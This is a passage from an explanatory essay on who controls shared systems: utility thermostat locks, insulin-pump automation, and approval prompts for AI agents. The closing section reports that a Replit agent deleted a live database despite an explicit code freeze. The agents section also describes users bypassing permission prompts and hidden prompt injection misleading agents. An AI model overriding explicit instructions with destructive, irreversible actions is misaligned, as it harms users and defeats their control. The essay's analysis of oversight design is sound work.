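That answers the claim that utilities can control any thermostat, but it would not have helped the English family while they slept. They had the authority to cool the house but not the ability, because they did not know anything had changed. A loud alert before the event would have solved most of the problem in Texas but very little of it in Colorado, where customers were awake and knew what they wanted to change, but Xcel had withdrawn their authority to do so. English removed his thermostat from the programme once he understood what had happened, according to KFYO's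 *Some Texans' smart thermostats are being raised remotely*.

### Queensland: consent that stays with the building

In Queensland, Australia, the network companies Energex and Ergon control the air conditioner itself through their PeakSmart programme. At times of very high demand, the company sends a signal through the power supply to a small receiver attached to the unit, capping how much electricity the unit can use. The unit keeps running in something like an economy mode, so the effect is usually milder than switching it off. Residents cannot remove the cap by lowering the target temperature, so they have less influence than an American householder with an override.

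Ergon Energy Network's *PeakSmart events* says that air conditioners may be limited only a few times a year and that customers won't notice a difference in comfort. One Nation, a right-wing party that opposes the practice, complains in *Energex Offers Glimpse Of Dystopian Energy Future* that Energex limited air conditioners in almost 170,000 homes and businesses six times in two months. That number suggests that a few times a year is not a dependable limit, though it doesn't show how uncomfortable people were.

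Owners can receive up to $400 for installing or converting an air conditioner. The receiver stays with the unit when they move out, and Energex acknowledges that a previous owner or occupant may have agreed to it. In new homes, the builder may have made the choice. Energex's *PeakSmart Builder Congratulations Flyer* tells buyers that their home already has a PeakSmart air conditioner.

Leaving the program is also slower than pressing a button, because Energex says only a licensed electrical contractor should remove the receiver. Energex arranges removal for customers who depend on life-support equipment. Ergon Energy Network's *PeakSmart Program terms & conditions* (2025) advise against joining if anyone in the home needs temperature-sensitive life-support equipment, but someone who moves in later may never see this warning.

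Energex decides when to limit a customer's air conditioner, but the customer bears most of the risk. Under the company's *PeakSmart Program terms & conditions*, a customer who reasonably believes that the programme has harmed the unit has, as far as the law permits, no remedy except to leave the programme.

### What overrides cost the grid

A lock is easier to justify if overrides would have defeated the purpose of the event. Nobody can say how many households would have overridden the change on 30 August, because the lock stopped them all. The 35 earlier events would be a better guide, but Xcel's public report on that quarter, *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), gives no override rate for AC Rewards and does not mention the lock. Xcel does treat frequent overrides as a problem in its programme for businesses, where it may remove customers who opt out too often, according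 to *One-Stop Smart Thermostat FAQs* (2020), a guide from One-Stop Efficiency Shop, an authorised Xcel installer.

A rough calculation shows how much could have been at stake. Xcel Energy's *Community Energy Report* for Denver lists 3,412 homes in AC Rewards in 2021, with a combined capacity to reduce demand by 4,538 kilowatts:

4,538 ÷ 3,412 ≈ 1.33 kilowatts per home

22,000 × 1.33 ≈ 29,300 kilowatts, or 29.3 megawatts

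Overriding a utility's thermostat change can push an air conditioner's power use above its normal average. Suppose a typical unit uses 3 kilowatts while running and normally runs two-thirds of the time, for an average of 2 kilowatts. During an event, its average falls to 0.67 kilowatts. If the resident cancels the change after the house has warmed up, the unit may run without a break to cool it down again. It then uses 3 kilowatts, 1 kilowatt more than it would have averaged without the event.

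The table shows the total reduction in demand at different override rates, which are assumptions:

| Households that override | Reduction if they return to normal use | Reduction if they each use 1 kilowatt more than normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.3 MW | 29.3 MW |
| 10% | 26.3 MW | 24.1 MW |
| 20% | 23.4 MW | 19.0 MW |
| 40% | 17.6 MW | 8.8 MW |

In the last column, overrides by 40% of households eliminate 70% of the benefit. The extra electricity use would last only until the houses had cooled down, but if many people overrode at the hottest moment, it would come when the grid had the least spare capacity.

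Even with no overrides, 29.3 megawatts is only about 4% of Comanche 3's full output. At an override rate of 20%, the lock itself would have saved between 6 and 10 megawatts, or roughly 1% of that output. The thermostats were also a small part of Xcel's demand-response programmes in Colorado, which the consultancy Brattle estimated in *Xcel Energy Colorado DR Study* (2022) could together reduce the summer peak by about 495 megawatts. A few megawatts can still matter if a grid is very close to a blackout, but Xcel would need to show that its grid was that close.

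Xcel could also make up for overrides by enrolling more homes. If 20% of households override and return to normal use, it needs 22,000 ÷ 0.8 = 27,500 homes to get the full 29.3 megawatts, or 5,500 more than it had. It signed up more than 6,300 in the first nine months of 2022. At the Colorado rates, 5,500 extra homes would cost $550,000 in sign-up credits and $137,500 a year. If overriding homes each use a kilowatt more than normal, Xcel would need about 12,000 extra homes instead of 5,500.

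A utility can plan for overrides only if it can predict how many households will override. If 20% do so on an ordinary hot day but 40% do so in a severe heatwave, a utility that planned for 20% will get a smaller cut in demand than it expected during the heatwave.

### Should a household be able to refuse in an emergency?

The best argument for locking thermostats is that a utility can place little reliance on a commitment that households can withdraw whenever it becomes inconvenient. One override adds only a kilowatt or two to demand, so each household can reasonably think its choice makes no difference. If enough of them think so, the utility may have to cut off whole areas, and those households will lose their air conditioning anyway, along with their lights and refrigerators. A lock prevents this by keeping everyone who accepted the payment from overriding.

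The households also cannot see the condition of the grid. Talarico thought that an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire. A prolonged blackout in a heatwave can be that dangerous, but households cannot tell from the words "energy emergency" how close a blackout is. Someone who overrides may therefore be deciding poorly because they lack information.

But the utility is just as poorly informed about the homes, and does not know whether the person inside is a healthy adult who wants to be cooler or a baby who is overheating. Older people, infants and people with some illnesses tolerate heat less well, so a setting that is a nuisance in one house can be dangerous in another. During a lock, a parent remains responsible for the baby but no longer has authority over the temperature, which breaks the HAVEit rule. The parent can still use a fan, or go elsewhere if they have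 somewhere to go.

Xcel also had a conflict of interest. It declared the emergency and had the authority to remove the override, and its own power plant had caused much of the shortage. Xcel has 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, according to Boston 25 News, so fewer than 2% of them had their thermostats locked to help supply the rest. This may be fair if those customers understood that they might not be able to cancel the adjustment, but it is less fair if they didn't.

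People can validly agree in advance to be overruled later. A guest at a party might hand a friend the car keys and ask the friend not to return them that night. The agreement is valid because the guest knows what the friend may refuse, why, and for how long. The clause on Xcel's web page was much vaguer and did not explain what counted as a system emergency, how warm a home might get, or how long a lock could last. It also conflicted with the promise that customers could opt out at any time.

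Asking for consent clearly at enrolment would help. Colorado Springs Utilities asks applicants whether they will allow small adjustments on days of high demand "or in the event of a system emergency". Customers therefore learn about emergency adjustments before they join, but not whether they could override them. Clearer wording also doesn't solve the problem that other people in the house haven't consented.

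A utility could keep most of the benefit of a lock with less risk. The thermostat measures the indoor temperature, so it could release the lock when the home reaches an agreed limit. The utility could also exempt homes where someone has a medical need, or let anyone override the lock but forfeit that year's credit. The last option would still discourage casual overrides, because people would tolerate mild discomfort to keep $25 but would not endanger a child for it. It would work less well for poorer households, who might endure dangerous heat to keep the money.

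### Britain's rules for chargers and appliances

Britain has written an override into law for one type of device. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 cover most new charge points sold for homes and workplaces in Great Britain. A charge point must come with default charging hours outside times of peak demand, and the owner can accept, change or remove them. If a company controls the charging as part of a demand-response service, the user must be able to override it, unless doing so could endanger someone's health or safety.

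The regulations also require a random delay, because many chargers following the same schedule could disturb the grid. Suppose 100,000 cars are set to start charging at 10 p.m., when electricity becomes cheaper, and each draws 7 kilowatts. Demand would jump by 700 megawatts at once, nearly as large a shock as the loss of Comanche 3. By default, each charger must therefore wait a random period of up to ten minutes, which spreads the increase to about 70 megawatts a minute. The limit can be raised remotely to 30 minutes.

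Users can also cancel the delay. If 10% of them did, 70 megawatts would arrive immediately and the other 630 would still be spread over ten minutes. The rule therefore works without locking the chargers, even if a minority of users cancel.

Utilities can more easily let drivers override a charging delay than let households override a limit on their air conditioning. Most cars stay parked for longer than they need to charge, so few drivers have a reason to override a short delay. In a heatwave, many households want to use their air conditioning at the same time, and cooling the house at midnight does not help someone who is too hot at five in the afternoon.

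The Energy Act 2023 lets ministers set requirements for a wider range of appliances that can respond to remote signals, such as heat pumps and home batteries. It also lets them require a licence for companies that control such appliances remotely. One contractor may control appliances for several utilities, so a mistake or cyberattack at that company could affect all their customers at once. A licence would let the regulator check the contractor's security and penalise it for failures. The Act does not guarantee households an override, and leaves ministers and the regulator to decide whether one must remain available when the grid is close to a blackout.

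## Automated insulin delivery: a patient and an algorithm share a dose

Automated insulin delivery systems adjust a patient's insulin every few minutes. Most users have type 1 diabetes, so their bodies make almost no insulin, the hormone that helps cells take sugar (glucose) out of the blood. Too little insulin can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acids in the blood, and too much can cause loss of consciousness or death. Most systems let the patient choose some doses, but one, the iLet, does not.

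### How the loop works

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends a reading every few minutes.
2. An algorithm, usually running on the pump, predicts where glucose is heading and works out how much insulin the patient needs.
3. The pump delivers that amount through a small tube under the skin, and the cycle starts again.

Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces or stops the background supply of insulin if it predicts a low level, increases the supply if it predicts a high one, and can add a correction dose.

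The patient still has to enter the grams of carbohydrate they are about to eat, and the pump calculates a dose from a ratio that they and their doctor have set. They can also give themselves a correction dose, or set a higher glucose target before exercise, because exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. After a meal, the patient's dose and the algorithm's adjustments act on the same glucose level at the same time, which is close to shared control in the strict sense.

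If a Control-IQ pump receives no sensor readings for about 20 minutes, it returns to the background insulin rates the patient has programmed. This is traded control. The patient has to check their glucose with a finger-prick meter and decide on any corrections, and may be out of practice, like a driver after a long stretch of automation.

### A forgotten lunch

Suppose a woman with a glucose level of 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) eats a lunch with 60 grams of carbohydrate and forgets to enter it in the pump. For her, one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, so the meal needs 6 units.

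When Control-IQ predicts a level above 180 mg/dL, it can give 60% of the dose that would bring her down to 110, at most once an hour. At 12:45 it predicts 200:

0.6 × (200 − 110) ÷ 30 = 1.8 units

At 13:45 it predicts 260. About 1.3 units of the first correction are still active, so it subtracts them:

0.6 × ((260 − 110) ÷ 30 − 1.3) ≈ 2.2 units

Ignoring changes in the background supply, she has now received 4 of the 6 units, much later than she needed them. At 14:00 she remembers lunch and enters all 60 grams. If the pump's calculator subtracts earlier insulin from corrections but not from meal doses, it recommends another 6 units. She would then have 10 units for a meal that needed 6, and would have to eat about 40 more grams of carbohydrate to cover the extra 4. Stopping the background supply would offset some of the excess, but perhaps not quickly enough.

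She and the algorithm have both delivered insulin for the same lunch. The pump can show her how much insulin is still active, but she has to notice the figure and work out that only 20 grams of carbohydrate remain uncovered.

### Two ways to divide the dosing

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, gives the patient much less to decide:

| Decision | Control-IQ | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | The patient and doctor program background rates and ratios. | The patient enters only body weight. |
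| Meals | The patient enters grams of carbohydrate. | The patient says which meal it is, and whether it is usual, larger or smaller. |
| Corrections | The algorithm or the patient gives them. | Only the algorithm gives them. |
| No sensor readings | The pump uses the programmed rates. | The pump uses rates the algorithm has learned, and corrects from meter readings the patient enters. |

An iLet patient can move the glucose target up or down by 10 mg/dL from its usual 120, but cannot change a dose.

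Control-IQ and the iLet both did better than the treatments they were compared with. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) describes the Control-IQ trial, and *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) describes the iLet trial. Both trials used a target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months.

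| | Control-IQ trial | iLet trial |
|---|---|---|
| People using the system | 112 | 219 |
| People in the comparison group | 56, with a pump and a sensor | 107, with their usual insulin delivery and a sensor |
| Ages | 14 to 71 | 6 to 79 |
| Length | 26 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Time in target range with the system | rose from 61% to 71% | rose from 51% to 65% |
| Time in target range in the comparison group | stayed at 59% | rose from 51% to 54% |
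| Adjusted difference in time in range | 11 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Adjusted difference in HbA1c | −0.33 percentage points | −0.5 percentage points |
| Episodes of severe low glucose | none in either group | 10 with the iLet, 3 without |

In each trial, the difference of 11 percentage points amounted to about 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. The systems may not be equally good, though, because the trials differed. The iLet group started with higher glucose and had more room to improve, but 30% of its comparison group already used a partly automated system, which made it harder for the iLet group to do better by comparison.

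Severe low glucose is the main uncertainty about the iLet. The rate was 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 without it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), but 13 episodes are too few to rule out a real increase. The iLet group reported 214 episodes of high glucose, and the comparison group reported two. Failures of the tube under the skin caused most of these episodes, but the researchers had to report such failures only for the iLet group, so this comparison means little.

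Both manufacturers supplied equipment for their trials, and two of the iLet researchers were employees and shareholders of Beta Bionics.

The case for the iLet is that many people miscount carbohydrate or set their ratios badly. People who started with the highest HbA1c gained most from it. The HAVEit rule supports taking a decision away from someone who cannot make it well. But a patient who knows that pizza raises their glucose for hours cannot use that knowledge through the pump. The algorithm's maximum dose was also not enough for two children in the trial, who had such long periods of high glucose that doctors prescribed them extra long-acting insulin.

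Control-IQ patients can override a dose, but the company and researchers can withdraw the automation. In March 2019, during the trial, they found a software error that sometimes stopped insulin for several hours or gave an unwanted dose when delivery restarted. As a precaution, they suspended the automation for 33 patients for a median of 14 days, until an update was ready. Brown and colleagues report no serious harm from the error.

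### Systems that need no meal announcement

A fully closed loop would detect a meal from the rise in glucose, so the patient would not need to remember to announce it. But the patient has already eaten by the time glucose rises, and insulin from a pump takes longer to act than most food takes to reach the blood. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) describes unannounced meals as one of the hardest remaining problems.

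Researchers now deliberately omit the meal announcement. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (Thabit, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two insulins in a simulation of missed meal doses, since a faster insulin might make up for some of the delay. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) gave adolescents unannounced breakfasts, some high in carbohydrate.

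The 2026 article *Fully closed-loop systems* describes Pancreas4ALL, a trial at a residential camp in which 16 adolescents spent three days under each of three conditions: exact carbohydrate entry, rough meal announcements and no announcements. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% under all three. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small to detect a difference between them, and three supervised days at a camp are easier to manage than a school term.

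*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (2025) describes a longer trial, involving 24 adolescents whose HbA1c was above target. Each used a fully closed loop for eight weeks and their usual pump for another eight. With the closed loop, they did not have to announce meals or calculate doses, but they could still influence the dose by pressing "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the algorithm more or less aggressive. The researchers told them not to use these buttons routinely.

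Fully closed-loop systems may suit type 2 diabetes sooner than type 1, because many people with type 2 still make some insulin. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) reports a trial of 26 adults on dialysis, in which time in range was 52.8% with a fully closed loop and 37.7% with conventional treatment. One participant had severe low blood sugar during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running. This counts against the system only if one judges the whole arrangement, including its interruptions, rather than the algorithm alone.

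### Separate devices and separate faults

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the parts of the loop as separate products. In 2018 it created a category for sensors that can connect to other devices, and in 2019 it added categories for pumps and algorithms. It calls the algorithm an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", which the American College of Physicians (2024) describes as software that adjusts insulin automatically by connecting to other devices. A patient can therefore use one company's sensor with another company's pump, and a manufacturer can replace one part without seeking approval for a whole new system.

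The disadvantage is that a patient with an unexpected high or low may not know which part caused it. Recent recalls and corrections show how differently the same symptom can arise:

- **The pump.** Software on some Tandem Mobi pumps wrongly detected a motor failure. The FDA notice told patients to silence the alarm, call Tandem and switch to their backup insulin.
- **The connection.** If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap in sensor readings, Control-IQ+, a later version of the algorithm, could misjudge the trend and deliver too much or too little insulin, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. recalls t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology*.
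- **The combination.** Some Tandem pumps could give an unexpected correction dose when paired with a G7 sensor, made by Dexcom, as AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes. The recall began in August 2025 and covered 122,958 units, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing*.

In the last two cases the sensor could be working normally, and Tandem had to correct its own software. To find such faults, investigators need to know what the sensor sent, what the algorithm calculated and what the pump delivered. FDA rules require pumps and algorithms to record critical events, and the companies can use these records to check communications between their devices. The records resemble those from the data recorder in an automated car, and have the same weakness if the companies disagree about what they mean.

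### Abbott's faulty sensors

On 24 November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give readings that were too low. Abbott (2025) said that internal testing had found the problem and that it came from one production line. About 3 million sensors in the United States were affected, and about half of these had already been used or had expired. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA confirms recalls for Abbott CGM sensors* attributes the problem to a build-up of carbon during manufacture.

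Abbott wrote to customers that day and told them to check their sensor's serial number on a website. The FDA issued its own alert on 2 December. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, though these reports do not prove that the fault caused each one. In February, the FDA placed the recall in its most serious class.

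A falsely low reading can lead the patient to eat unnecessary sugar and a connected algorithm to withhold insulin the patient needs. A falsely high reading, the fault behind a smaller Abbott recall in 2024, could make an algorithm deliver too much insulin. The algorithm cannot compare the sensor with a finger-prick reading unless the patient takes one. Abbott advised patients to use a meter when a reading did not match their symptoms, but it sells these sensors to replace most finger-prick tests. Symptoms can also be ambiguous, since drowsiness or confusion can accompany both very high and very low glucose.

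Michael Ford, a 68-year-old from Alameda, California, died on 17 November 2025, a week before the announcement. His son and carer, Davonte, had given him sugar after a low-glucose alert. The sensor had shown 68 mg/dL, according to McCune Law Group, the family's lawyers. When paramedics tested his blood, they measured 551 mg/dL. "I felt like I was at fault," Davonte told NBC News, as Newswav reports.

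The son had followed medical guidance and had no sign that the alert was false. The charity Patient Safety Learning reports that the sensor came from a recalled production lot, but its serial number was not on Abbott's list and the death was not in Abbott's count. The family's lawsuit alleges that Abbott knew about the defect earlier and did not disclose it. The FDA's classification of the recall does not settle that claim, because it rates the danger of the product rather than legal liability.

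### Parents and carers at a distance

Young children cannot count carbohydrates or respond to an alarm, so a parent is the user in practice. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* summarises a 13-week trial with 102 children aged 2 to 6. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ and from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care. Two children using Control-IQ had a severe low and one developed ketoacidosis. One child in the smaller standard-care group had a severe low.

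Many sensors let parents follow a child's glucose on their own phones, but not control the treatment. A mother at work who sees a low reading may have to phone the school and ask a teacher to give the child juice. The teacher can act but may not understand the reading, and if the school misses the call, nobody can respond.

Some user-built systems also let someone order a dose remotely. AndroidAPS, for example, can take commands by text message, which the sender confirms with a code. A parent can then give a child insulin for lunch without relying on the school. But if the child eats only half the lunch, or a school nurse has already given a dose, the child can get too much insulin, as in the forgotten-lunch example.

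### Patients who build their own systems

AndroidAPS began among patients and parents who did not want to wait for commercial systems. They wrote software that connects existing sensors and pumps, and published it for free. Anyone who builds such a system can change its targets, limits and code, which gives the patient a power that a manufacturer would normally keep.

Burnside and colleagues tested this type of software in New Zealand in the CREATE trial (2022). They assigned 44 people to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation for 24 weeks. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the open-source system and fell from 58% to 55% without it. No one in either group had a severe low or ketoacidosis. The researchers supplied and supported the equipment, so the trial is good evidence for the algorithm but weaker evidence that patients can build and maintain the system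 safely at home.

Responsibility is harder to assign, because the makers of the sensor and pump can argue that they never approved the combination, and the volunteers who wrote the code do not sell a product. In 2019, the FDA warned against unauthorised systems after a patient using one received an overdose of insulin. In January 2023, the agency cleared Tidepool Loop, an algorithm based on one of the patients' projects. Its users lose some freedom to alter the software, but an organisation now has a legal duty to investigate faults and issue corrections.

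### Trust, burden and alarms

Automation saves a patient work only if using it doesn't take too much work. Messer and colleagues followed 92 young people who started on an early Medtronic system, the 670G, and reported in 2020 that 30% had stopped using its automation within six months. Their reasons included the number of alarms, trouble calibrating the sensor and the time needed to use the system.

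Later systems need fewer finger-prick tests, and users seem to leave the automation on. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, found that 9,451 users had the automation running for a median of 94.2% of the time over a year. But the study included only people with at least 12 months of data, so it leaves out those who gave up early. *Control-IQ Technology Positively Impacts Patient Reported Outcome Measures and Glycemic Control* reports benefits for young people at a hospital in Ottawa, but all of them started Control-IQ. With no comparison group, other changes over the 16 weeks may have contributed.

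High use can reflect well-placed trust or a habit of not checking, and false alarms can damage that trust without making patients check more. In November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that wrongly detected a blockage. The pump then stopped insulin until the patient acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America (2026).

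Stopping insulin delivery protects a patient from an overdose, but a pump cannot safely stay stopped the way a car can stay parked at the roadside. Pumps use fast-acting insulin, so a patient who sleeps through an alarm at 1 a.m. may have almost none left in their body by morning. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the first wearable sensor that tracks both glucose and ketones, the acids that build up when insulin runs out. The ketone reading could reveal an interruption in delivery that a faulty glucose reading hides, provided that the same fault does not affect both measurements. The alarm must also wake someone who can restart the pump.

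## AI agents in a user's accounts: which actions need approval

An insulin pump can change only a few doses, whereas an AI agent with access to someone's email, files and payment card can do much of what that person can do online. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells agents based on them, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Most current agents use a large language model, which interprets the user's instructions as text and can misread them.

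If an agent needed approval for every step, supervising it could take the user almost as long as doing the work. Without any approval requirement, it could delete files or spend money by mistake. Someone therefore has to decide which actions need approval.

### How permission works

Suppose a man asks an agent to clear out his inbox and cancel a magazine subscription. When he connects his email account, the provider asks which permissions, or scopes, he wants to grant. If he lets the agent read messages but not send them, the provider's servers will reject any attempt to send one, however the agent interprets his request.

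Within those scopes, many agents show an approval prompt before an action that could do damage. The man can say yes or no, or choose "don't ask again". The last option gives consent in advance and has the same weakness as Xcel's emergency clause, because he cannot foresee everything it will cover. He can also press a stop button, but this does not bring back an email the agent has already sent.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes auto mode, which replaced this as the default for most new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. In auto mode, a second program, the classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude Code then looks for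 a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secret data to an outsider. To carry them out, users must leave this mode or run the command themselves. Users can switch modes with a keystroke unless their employer has restricted the choice, so the user, the employer and Anthropic all have some change authority.

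*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes separating what an agent may do from how independently it may do it. An agent with permission to make payments might be allowed only to propose them, to make them after approval, or to make them alone up to a limit. At the highest level of independence, it can also delegate part of its authority to other agents. The user may then have approved one agent without knowing that another will do the work.

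### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role they leave to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale to rate the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, calls for stricter governance at each higher level. The holiday examples in this table are illustrations:

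| User's role | How user and agent divide the work | Booking a holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action. | The user tells the agent to search for flights to Lisbon on 3 May. |
| Collaborator | They plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point. | Both edit the same itinerary. |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. | The agent asks whether a late flight is acceptable. |
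| Approver | The agent involves the user only if it fails, meets a high risk or needs permission. | The agent asks before it pays. |
| Observer | The user can read a log and switch the agent off, but has no other part. | The user finds the tickets in the inbox. |

The names can mislead because two scales use "consultant" for different parties. In an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative.

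An approver may have less influence than the name suggests. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals", and the usage data show why this is a concern.

### How often users approve and interrupt

In its February study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

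Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. It concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean that the user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more cautious interpretation of the same figures, which is that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

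Claude also stopped by itself, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these cases and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%.

Anthropic estimated that, in a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, 73% had some human involvement and 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the work later. The study covers only one company's models, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake.

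### How carefully users check

In its August study, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every proposed action were safe, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a programming task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

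The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have read less carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier would block a harmless one. Anthropic has an interest in the result because the product it sells is more useful when it runs longer without stopping. Still, the gap is so wide that these objections are unlikely to explain all of it.

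Users had already found ways around the approval prompts. In June 2026, almost half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule to let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People paid more attention when the agent showed them a whole plan, and they rejected 39% of these plans. They may have found a plan easier to judge than a single line of code. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate does not necessarily mean better supervision.

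There is less independent evidence, partly because the companies that sell agents hold the usage records. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers valued agents but kept control of the design and checked the results. This fits Anthropic's account of active supervision, though people may describe themselves as more careful than they are, and being observed can make them more careful than usual.

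Older research on browser warnings suggests that people don't inevitably ignore them. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in 2013 and found that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's. The browsers differed in their users as well as their designs, so design may explain only part of the gap.

### A rule for when to ask

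A question is worth asking if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the trouble it causes. The calculation needs four numbers:

- p is the chance that the action is right.
- L is the loss if it is wrong.
- d is the chance that the user catches the error when asked.
- c is the cost of asking, such as the interruption and the delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the user catches a share d of the errors, so the expected cost is c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L. Asking is therefore better when:

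d(1 − p)L > c

Suppose an agent is 98% likely to be right, a mistake would cost $1,000, and asking for approval takes $2 worth of the user's time. The expected loss without asking is 0.02 × $1,000 = $20. If the user would catch half of the errors, asking saves an average of $10, so it is worth the $2. If the user would catch only 5% of them, asking saves an average of $1, which is less than the value of the user's time.

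Banik and Hovakimyan's rule for switching control assumes that a handover always succeeds if the machine requests it. An approval request can fail even when the user answers, because the user may say yes to a mistake. The value of d captures this, and Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of its size. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Who checks the action | d | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
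| A user early in a session | 0.17 | $3.40 |
| A user after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | $1.00 |
| The automatic classifier | 0.89 | $17.80 |

Like Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout, a user can deal properly with only so many requests. The same question would therefore be worth asking early in a session but not late. Each unnecessary prompt takes a few seconds and may also make the next one less effective.

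The table does not mean software should make every check. The classifier may detect a command that would wipe a disk, but it cannot determine whether the man with the magazine subscription would rather keep it until Christmas. His d is probably much higher for that question than for a line of code, because the answer depends on what he wants. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, add that referring a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it.

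The rule ignores the possibility that a user may reject an action that was right. If that happens often, asking for approval is less worthwhile than the formula implies.

### Irreversible actions and overconfident agents

Mirsky and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may move a routine appointment by itself but should not cancel an important meeting. The two actions differ in L, which depends on how easily someone can repair the mistake. Restoring a deleted file from a backup may take ten minutes, while the only copy of a company's accounts may be irreplaceable.

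When L is very large, asking nearly always passes the test but may offer little protection. Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost $100,000, p is still 0.98 and the user catches 5% of errors. Without asking, the expected loss is $2,000. Asking saves $100, far more than the $2 it costs, yet $1,900 of the expected loss remains. A backup that reduces the damage to $500 would cut the expected loss to $10, and the agent would no longer need to ask. Designers can similarly limit the damage by making the agent save emails as drafts, or by delaying payments so the user can cancel them. If they cannot make an action reversible, it is safer to deny the agent access or have a second person check.

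The rule also depends on a good estimate of p, which often comes from the agent. In the $1,000 example with d = 0.5, asking is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.996. An agent that is right 98% of the time but puts its chance at 99.9% would calculate that asking saves only 50 cents, so it would not ask. Its confidence has to be accurate to within about a percentage point, which is difficult in an unfamiliar situation. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page can make the estimate worse by misleading the agent about what its user wants.

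Claude asks questions more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments, so for actions that could do serious harm, a fixed limit is safer than the agent's own judgment of when to stop. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although a tired reviewer would do no better than the testers in its experiment.

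### Replit: an instruction that did not bind

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

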